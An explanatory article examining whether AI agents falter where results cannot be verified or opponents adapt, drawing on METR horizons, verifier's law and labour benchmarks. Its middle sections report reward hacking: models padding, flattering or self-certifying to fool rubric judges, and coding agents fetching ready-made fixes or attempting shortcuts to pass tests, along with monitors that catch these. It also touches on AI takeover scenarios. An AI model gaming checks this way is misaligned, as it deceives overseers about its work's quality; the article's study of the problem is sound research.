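# Adversarial and unverifiable settings as a limit on AI agents

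## What is the proposed limit on AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools towards a goal, with little human help. Given a budget and a week in June, for example, an agent can book a holiday by searching for flights, comparing hotels, filling in the forms and paying. Agents also write and repair software, and they have improved fast at that work. The proposed limit applies to work where nobody can check the result and other people have reason to make the agent fail, such as negotiation, politics and long contests between attackers and defenders. Some researchers expect agents to falter at such work, or at least to gain no edge over people. If these researchers are right, agents could keep getting better at software for years without getting much better at outmanoeuvring people, an ability that several of the more frightening forecasts about AI depend on.

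The claim joins two conditions, the lack of a verifier and the presence of an opponent. A verifier is anything that can score a result cheaply and reliably. The rules of sudoku are a verifier: filling the grid may take an hour, but checking a full grid takes a minute. Programmers have test suites, which run a piece of code and report whether its outputs are right, and mathematicians have proof checkers. An unverifiable task is a task whose result nobody can score cheaply, soon or without dispute. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out whether the diet does most people any good. (Wei's "law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it.)

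An adversarial setting is one in which others gain when the agent fails and change their behaviour in response to what the agent does. When someone buys a used car, for example, every pound they overpay goes to the seller, and a seller who notices that the buyer is in a hurry will hold out for more. A setting can be difficult without being adversarial. Rain can ruin a picnic, but nobody gains when it does, and the rain does not respond to what the picnickers do.

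Verifiability comes in degrees. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be scored tomorrow, and an election forecast can be scored in some months. A company's ten-year strategy may never get a score that everyone accepts, because nobody sees what the rejected strategy would have earned.

### What agents can already do

The best-known measure of agents' skill at digital work comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models. METR has over a hundred tasks, and for most of them it pays skilled people to do the task and times them. It then has each model try every task six times and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17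 minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours, from METR's data file, with a wide margin of error (2.7 to 10.4 hours). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That was still the page's last logged update when Metavert read the data file on 6 October 2026, so METR's chart has not kept up with the newest models.

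The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. It is only a rough boundary between what a model can and cannot do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The estimates seem fairly robust to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

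Developers' own demonstrations run longer than METR's tasks and are harder to judge. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the announcement with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the code or logs, and had not reported checking whether the agents copied one of the many student operating systems available online. The reviewers still counted the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck.

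METR chose tasks that are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria a program can check. Such tasks leave little room for an opponent who reacts. METR cautions that most jobs are different, since they involve dealing with other people and have no score a program could compute. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic test.

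### Why the two conditions need separate evidence

Crossing the two conditions gives four kinds of work:

| | No opponent | An opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier | Writing code that has tests | Poker |
| No verifier | Choosing a research direction | A lobbying campaign |

In poker, it is immediately clear who has won a hand, but a style of play that wins steadily against one opponent may lose to another who has studied it. Choosing a research direction in mathematics involves no such opponent, but it is hard because nobody can grade the choice at the time. Richard Hamilton worked out a possible route to a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but nobody could be sure it would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. A lobbying campaign combines both difficulties. During the campaign, the other side hires its own lobbyists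 and rewrites its case. The bill passes or fails perhaps two years later, and people then argue over whether the campaign made any difference.

Applying evidence from one cell of the table to another therefore requires an argument. Passing every test suite doesn't show how an agent would perform against someone who wants it to fail. An agent that beats professional poker players has handled opponents, but in a game with a fixed set of legal moves and a chip count that shows who is winning. Lobbying has no fixed set of moves. The same caution applies to failures. If agents choose poor research topics, the only cause may be a lack of feedback, so the failure doesn't show that they are easy to trick.

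The same skill can also fall in different cells depending on how it is used. An agent that forecasts an election for a client has no opponent, but if it bets on its forecast, it faces opposing traders who gain from its errors and can learn from its bets.

### Who has proposed the limit

Two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, proposed an early version of this limit in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They were responding to the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and end up destroying much or all of humanity. They argued that superior information processing helps most with work that others can evaluate once it is done, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, and helps less and less with long-term strategy, where the world becomes unpredictable for everyone. They concluded that an AI system with long-term goals would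 have no insurmountable advantage over people assisted by AI tools that have only short-term goals.

In 2022, as Barak and Edelman noted in that essay, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Wei says it now works in a general sense. This weakens their argument less than it may seem to, because they expected AI to surpass people at software engineering and hacking and placed the limit elsewhere. A reader's comment beneath the essay raises a separate objection, which doesn't depend on this progress. The reader argues that an AI system needs only one field in which very elaborate strategy gives it a large advantage, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns does not rule out the danger.

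Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower claim, which is easier to test, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". The essay compares AI to electricity and argues that its effects will be profound but gradual. They think there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations leave AI room to far surpass people, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they think the "irreducible error" is high and human performance is already close to that limit. This is the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because the events themselves are partly random. They predicted that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

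The proposed limit is worded more narrowly than many summaries of it. A system that changes people's opinions about a tax has persuaded them, but it has not got them to act against their own interest. Likewise, predicting exchange rates well does not show that a system can predict elections.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* (a scenario in which AI progress is very rapid), objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no particular reason to think that human forecasters are near the best possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never meant people working without tools. They argued that people are capable because they master tools, including AI, so advances in AI can improve the performance of people as well as AI systems.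 They also explained that the irreducible error can change over time, since better polling improves forecasts. They argued that forecasting is unlike chess, where huge amounts of computation can give a machine a decisive advantage in speed. They think that well-trained teams with fairly simple software can extract almost as much from the available data as anyone could.

So they clarified the prediction and kept it. If the rules let a team copy its AI forecaster's number, though, the clarified version is a weak test, because the AI can hardly outperform the team, however skilled it is. The original wording, which specified simple automated tools, leaves more to test.

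Opinions differ on how the test is going. One response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems had probably tied with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), found the best people and the best AI systems too close to tell apart with confidence. A tie is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which only a clear lead for AI would refute. Alexander, who generally disagrees with the pair, acknowledges that he has not found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He calls it a great test case and expects a decisive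 answer within two years.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AI agents do badly in adversarial and unverifiable settings can mean at least three things. An absolute limit would mean that agents perform poorly by any standard. A limit relative to people would mean that they perform worse than skilled people. A limit relative to people using AI would mean that they gain no decisive advantage over people who have their own AI tools.

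A hypothetical example shows how these limits differ. Suppose an agent runs lobbying campaigns and wins one in ten. That looks like an absolute limit. If experienced lobbyists with equally difficult bills win three in ten, the agent is also limited relative to people. If they too win only one in ten, the work is hard and the agent is no worse at it than anybody else. Now suppose a better agent wins four in ten, while the lobbyists win three on their own and four when they use AI to draft letters and count votes. The agent is no longer limited relative to people, but it is still limited relative to people using AI.

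Barak and Edelman define the limit relative to people using AI. They say they do not claim it would be impossible to build an AI system that makes and carries out long-term plans. They compare two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AI in every post. They write that an AI chief executive's advantage over a human one would be muted, if it existed at all, which is still not a claim that the AI would do worse.

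Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less clear. Their 2025 prediction covers trained people even without tools, while the later guide emphasizes people with tools, which brings them close to Barak and Edelman. They don't predict in either text that agents will be worse than people. Alexander reports a very slight human lead outside finance, but he treats it as a gap that current trends would close within a year, not as a limit. Wei expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others, which leaves open how people would do at either.

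Both pairs of sceptics argue for a limit that would apply to people as well as agents, since an event too random for an agent to predict is also too random for a person. An agent's poor result in an adversarial or unverifiable setting therefore supports their view only if skilled people, using their usual tools, do about as poorly. If people do well where agents fail, the randomness of the world cannot explain the failure, and better training might bring agents up to the human level.

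## Why would the lack of a verifier hold an agent back?

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training reinforces the ones that a verifier accepts. For work without a verifier, developers have to train on another signal, and the ones they have tried so far are easier to fool.

### The training loop

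Training starts with a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. For a single maths problem, one round goes roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several answers, say eight. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The verifier gives each answer a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are right.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score. The right answers end up at +0.75 and the wrong ones at −0.25.
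4. The program adjusts the model so that the word choices in the right answers become slightly more likely and those in the wrong answers slightly less likely.
5. The program moves on to another problem and repeats the process.

The comparison in step 3 comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing in 2025 that scoring final answers can produce strong reasoning without grading the intermediate steps.

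Many versions also include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) amounts to maximizing

average verifier score − β × drift from the starting model,

where the drift is the difference between the two models' word probabilities and β sets how much it counts. The same guide lists the fields in which a program can supply the score: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games.

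Now suppose the model has to advise a bakery on whether to open a second shop across town. It can write eight memos as easily as eight answers to a maths problem, but step 2 fails because nothing can score the memos that day. Giving every memo the same score doesn't help, because each score then equals the average, and step 4 needs scores that differ from it.

Without a verifier, developers can still train a model to imitate memos written by experts, but imitation seems to teach less than reinforcement learning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) compared the two methods on mathematics, where both are possible. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that were not in the training data, the model scored 83% at the start, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning.

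### Verifier's law on two tasks

Wei's "law" is that AI is easier to train on more verifiable tasks. It has five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth); checking a solution takes seconds; the verifier can check many solutions at once; the score closely tracks the solution's quality (low noise); and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them (graded reward). The table applies these conditions to a coding task and to the bakery's decision.

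| Condition | Fixing a program that mishandles leap years | Opening a second bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: 29 February exists in 2028 and not in 2027 | Partly: the owner may want profit and the staff may want steady hours |
| Fast checking | Yes: the tests run in seconds | No: the accounts take two or three years |
| Checking at scale | Yes: thousands of copies can run at once | No: there is one town and one shop |
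| Low noise | Mostly, though the tests may miss a case | No: a road closure can ruin a sensible plan |
| Graded reward | Yes: the share of tests passed | Yes: profit, if the shop opens |

The bakery does well only on the last condition, and even there a decision not to open produces no profit figure to compare.

People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by preparing materials in advance. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of an answer key for a maths contest and a set of test cases for a coding problem. For the bakery, someone could collect the accounts of a thousand past openings and score each memo on whether it predicted the result. That would make checking fast, but the accounts would cover only shops that somebody thought worth opening.

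Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved them so far. This evidence is one-sided because, as he also points out, a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few cases that could show how well AI learns without a verifier. And because the law is about how easy training is, AI could still learn an unverifiable task by a slower route.

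### Expensive, slow, disputed and impossible checks

People use "hard to verify" for several different problems. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) separates tasks that software can at least partly check, such as code and mathematics, from tasks that are hard or expensive to check. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that evaluation can be hard because the goal is unclear, or because nobody can easily tell whether a clear goal has been met. For training, it helps to separate four cases:

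- **Expensive.** An engineer needs a week to check the plans for a bridge. There is a right answer, and it costs a week's pay.
- **Slow.** A pension reform passes this year, and its effect on retired people will show in twenty years.
- **Disputed.** Two editors read the same short story, and one would publish it while the other would not.
- **Impossible.** A patient recovers after surgery, and nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered without it.

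Expensive checks should stop holding agents back first, because developers can pay for them. Ten thousand expert reviews, for example, can serve as rewards or as training data for a cheaper model that predicts the experts' conclusions. The price should also fall as AI tools take over parts of the checking.

Money helps much less with the other three. It can't make the effects of a pension reform arrive sooner, though a developer can train on older reforms whose effects are already visible. Hiring more editors produces an average opinion of the story, and a model trained on that average learns to please a typical editor. A developer can't pay to find out what would have happened to the patient without surgery. The bakery's decision is mostly slow to check, but part of it can't be checked at all, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

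### Why long tasks weaken the signal

Barak and Edelman gave a further reason for doubt, and it applies even when a verifier is waiting at the end of the task. Suppose that an agent gets its reward only after the last step and that each step carries some chance of a dead end, a mistake from which the attempt can't recover. The chance of a useful signal then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a dead end per step, the share of attempts that survive is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every step:

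- after 20 steps, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%
- after 100 steps, 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A developer would therefore need about three attempts for each one that survives on the short task and about 170 on the long one, and each attempt at the long task takes five times as many steps. An attempt that survives may still not have succeeded.

The arithmetic is right, but the 5% isn't fixed. Today's agents start from pretrained models, which already avoid many of the mistakes a beginner would make. If the chance of a dead end at each step falls from 5% to 1%, about 37% of 100-step attempts avoid one, roughly the same share as for 20-step attempts at 5%. An agent that notices its mistakes and undoes them can also continue after some errors that would otherwise have ended the attempt, though it loses time.

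Rewards for intermediate steps help too, since an attempt that fails in the end can still earn some reward for the parts it got right. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing an experiment in which two programs argue over what digit a picture shows while a judge sees only six pixels. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met revealed progress since GPT-3.5 that a pass-or-fail score missed. The two replies depend on each other, because the earliest attempts were so poor that even the 14 requirements would barely have distinguished them. The post covers a single task with three attempts per model, and the task has a known correct solution, so it can't show that the same hidden progress is happening on tasks that lack one.

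The remaining reply concerns resets. Barak and Edelman argued that training succeeded in chess partly because a program can return to a position and try another move, which isn't possible in the real world. But it is possible in much software work, where developers can restore a code repository to its state before a bug was fixed and let an agent try the repair as often as they like. A simulated town would allow the same for bakeries, but the agent would learn how simulated customers behave. All three replies are strongest for tasks like software, where verifiers were already available.

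### Rubrics and model judges

Without a verifier, developers usually rely on a model that scores answers. They can train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, or give a language model, called the judge, a rubric to mark against. The criteria for the bakery memo might be that it estimates the rent, names the nearest competitor and states what would change the recommendation, but a memo full of invented numbers could meet all three.

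*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise slows training but tends to average out over many answers. Bias is more harmful because it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose the judge gives long memos an extra two points. A padded memo that deserves 6 then scores 8 and beats a concise one that deserves 7, so training reinforces the padding. The next batch of memos is longer, and the effect builds up. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises while quality stays flat or falls. Besides length, the paper names flattery and self-certification, in which an answer vouches for its own quality. Earlier work by He and colleagues, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found models adding wordy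 self-evaluations that fooled the judge.

One way to detect the problem is to score the answers with a second, stronger judge that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this with models trained on medical and scientific questions, and found that they were learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. To counter this, it left out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same criteria each time. Leaving out 30–50% worked best. The stronger judge's scores rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and the gap between the two judges narrowed but did not close.

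But a stronger judge may have its own biases. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model decide whether a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, which a program can compute exactly. The researchers deliberately damaged the verifier in seven ways and compared the results with training on exact rewards. In every repeat of the experiment, the model earned less true reward with an over-generous verifier than with exact rewards, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

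Even an unbiased judge is limited to what its raters know. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on scientific writing, notes that non-experts' preferences can't certify that a text is expert quality. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) tries to restore a verifier by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, but someone still has to decide which choice is correct.

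### How agents game a test suite

Tests are proxies too, as Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team wants a verifier to be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and be hard for a model to exploit. In the team's view, most existing verifiers meet two of these three criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what users want. Model judges are cheap and cover more, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Expert review reflects what users want and is hard to exploit, but it costs too much to use at scale.

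In the team's main experiment, agents repair bugs from real software projects. Automated review of the agents' command logs found shortcuts such as looking up the original repair online. Agents retrieved a ready-made solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Training based only on test results would reinforce these shortcuts.

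The team therefore added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and lowers the reward when it detects a shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer checked recent attempts for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

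| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The unmonitored agent did better on the tests, but more than two-fifths of its passes came from attempts with a detected shortcut.

These rates count only the shortcuts that the team's monitor detects. Since the same monitor set the penalties during training, the drop from 28.57% to 0.56% could partly reflect agents switching to shortcuts it misses. Updating the list makes this less likely but can't rule it out. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) offers a partial check by planting known loopholes in its tasks so that a program can reliably detect every use of them, though it doesn't count the use of other loopholes.

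Longer tasks give agents more time to look for loopholes. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software jobs that take hours, agents attempted at least one shortcut on 15 of the 20 audited tasks. These attempts used between 5% and 45% of the tokens (pieces of text) that honest work on the same task required, which gives agents an incentive to cheat. None of the attempts earned any reward, so a well-built verifier can block such shortcuts for now.

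Qwen's results on less testable work are more mixed. For web pages, a judge that looked at code and screenshots could be fooled by increasingly long code, while one that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem. For whole programs written from scratch, the judge was an agent, which sometimes repaired the code before grading it. After the team had improved the instructions several times, the strongest judge picked the best of up to four attempts about 70% of the time. Training on data selected by a judge raised a model's score to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size. Training on about twice as much data without using the judge gave a slightly higher score of 24.8.

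The team also tried learning from users, who were the company's own senior engineers. Apart from their opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages expressed no clear verdict, 20% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Even so, a model trained on this feedback solved 28.1% of tasks on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for one trained by plain imitation. The engineers could soon see whether the code worked, but a bakery owner reading a memo can only report whether it sounds convincing. A memo may well sound more convincing if it flatters the owner's hopes.

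### Does the skill transfer?

The lack of a verifier would matter much less if the skills agents learn on verifiable tasks carried over to unverifiable ones. For example, a model that has learned to check its own reasoning in algebra might also check the reasoning in a business plan.

Most of the clear successes involve transfer between tasks that both have verifiers. In the counterexample experiment, reinforcement improved the model's results on four standard benchmarks outside its training data, but a program can mark the answers on all four. Even this kind of transfer can fail. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, with another model as the verifier. On mathematical questions, one model's accuracy rose from 65% to 73% on problems it hadn't seen. On a benchmark covering many subjects, the same method raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points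 on the questions used in training and lowered it by 1.4 points on new ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) argues that individual successes can't establish a general rule. It attributes the difference to the reasoning strategies a model learns, and reports that changing those strategies improved transfer considerably.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers the most direct comparison, because it varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on either. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But gains on open-ended tasks levelled off with a verifier, whatever the training questions were, and further gains required a reward model. Developers who want those gains therefore have to accept a score that a model can learn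 to game. The experiments used fairly small models that gave single replies without extended reasoning, and skills may transfer differently in agents that work for hours.

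## How well do agents do work that no test can grade?

People can judge work that no program can score, though slowly and at some expense. In studies from 2025 and 2026, people judged agents' code, freelance projects, office work and AI research, and mostly accepted much less of it than automatic scores would suggest. Judges now accept more than they did, but automatic scores have risen too, and there is little evidence that the gap between acceptance rates and scores is shrinking.

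### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded an AI agent's code both with tests and by human review. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 jobs from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that the projects could not adopt any of them as they stood, including the four that had passed every test. They roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of those four, while the jobs had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. Typical faults were missing documentation and too few tests for the new code, which the original tests could not detect.

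In a larger comparison in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project adopts, to review 296 changes that AI models had written for three projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had adopted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of their rejections must reflect taste or standards that have changed since.

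METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Even then, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were only poor in style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit, because the agents had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again.

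### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index covers work further from programming, such as architectural drawings, animation, audio editing and product design. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and kept 240 of the projects. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

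At the launch in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best result rose from 6 of the 240 projects to about 38, an increase too large to be luck. Luck could explain the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which is only about five projects.

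Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the limit in the newer tests was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The agents also had better software around them, including a second agent that criticised the work before they handed it in. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is fairer because both ran in this newer set-up, and the rate still nearly doubled from one to the other.

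Agents can score low on the index for reasons other than poor judgment. Scale Labs found that 17.6% of failed projects in its analysis had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as videos that stopped early. A program could catch many of those faults. Amateurish quality was the most common problem, at 45.6% (some projects had more than one fault), and it is much harder to check automatically. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was far better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were still crude.

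The length of a job also predicts an agent's success less well here than in software. METR's time horizon relies on agents failing more often at tasks that take people longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the freelancer's hours increased. Agents can fail at work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. A long horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't imply that an agent can do a freelancer's ten-hour job.

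Agents did much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, which are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues found in *GDPval* (2025) that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of the finished work. In the same month, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so agents' performance on work without an automatic test depends heavily on the kind of work.

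OpenAI has since made a second version of GDPval for internal use, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Without the scores themselves, this gain doesn't show how close the model is to an expert, and it can't be compared directly with the 2025 results because the tasks are different.

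The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the successors to both. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two successors lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

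### Unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest of these tests for agents. The test used the central questions of two papers that were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it learned from. An agent running Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. For each question, a researcher who had co-written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The persona paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1.

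The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and surveyed the earlier research, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' early ideas. They struggled when an idea failed. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

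More feedback might not have helped. An AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They did not cheat in any significant way, though. When the experiments failed to support their more exciting claims, they dropped those claims instead of hiding the results.

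Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had spent months on their research, while the agents had six days. The instructions required a paper, so an agent that found nothing worth publishing still had to write one. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-authored the study, are sceptical about rapid AI progress, and the results support their view. The team discloses the core members' views as a possible bias.

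Some evidence weakens these objections. A second test of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, produced many of the same failures. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Before the main experiments, twelve of the study's co-authors gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic.

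Kirgis and colleagues mention that AI systems have had papers accepted before, including one by Sakana's AI Scientist at a 2025 workshop and one by Intology's Zochi at a main conference that year. They give these results less weight because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

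An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that the length of the project was not the main problem. In that experiment, an agent running Opus 4.6 built and published an iPhone app without help. Publishing an app takes many steps, but it is much easier to tell whether an app works than whether a research idea is worth another three days of work.

### Replacing the human judge with a program

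Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it for the Remote Labor Index. It built an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate for four older models, and then applied it to two newer ones:

| Models | Human evaluators accepted | Automated judge accepted |
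|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress. But it made the newer models look more than twice as capable as the human evaluators found them. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around to notice this, and agents are still poor at operating such programs.

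Smaller disagreements elsewhere suggest that automatic grading works better for some tasks than others. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. In the research experiment, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, but listed the fatal faults among many minor ones. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers can distinguish good papers from bad or would reject any paper.

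Human verdicts have weaknesses too. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, but nearly all the work fails, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline cases, which become more common as agents improve.

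### Ambiguous goals

Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy up the customer list before Friday's mailing. The agent has to work out what "tidy" means. The manager probably wants duplicates removed, but may not want to drop everyone who hasn't ordered in a year. If one company appears at two addresses, the agent should ask whether it should get one letter or two. It should also notice if the file is last year's list, because tidying that list wouldn't help with the mailing.

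The main tests of professional work leave out most work that is hard to grade. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them, the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. It concludes that their tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, so it can't measure whether an agent asks the client good questions.

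Epoch's tests come closer, because the models have to gather the context for a task themselves. The research experiment required a related skill, since the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer and when to abandon a plan. Kirgis and colleagues connect the agents' failure to language models' known tendency to accept the premise of a request without questioning it. Their evidence includes SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which models still fall short, though they do far better on technically harder tests.

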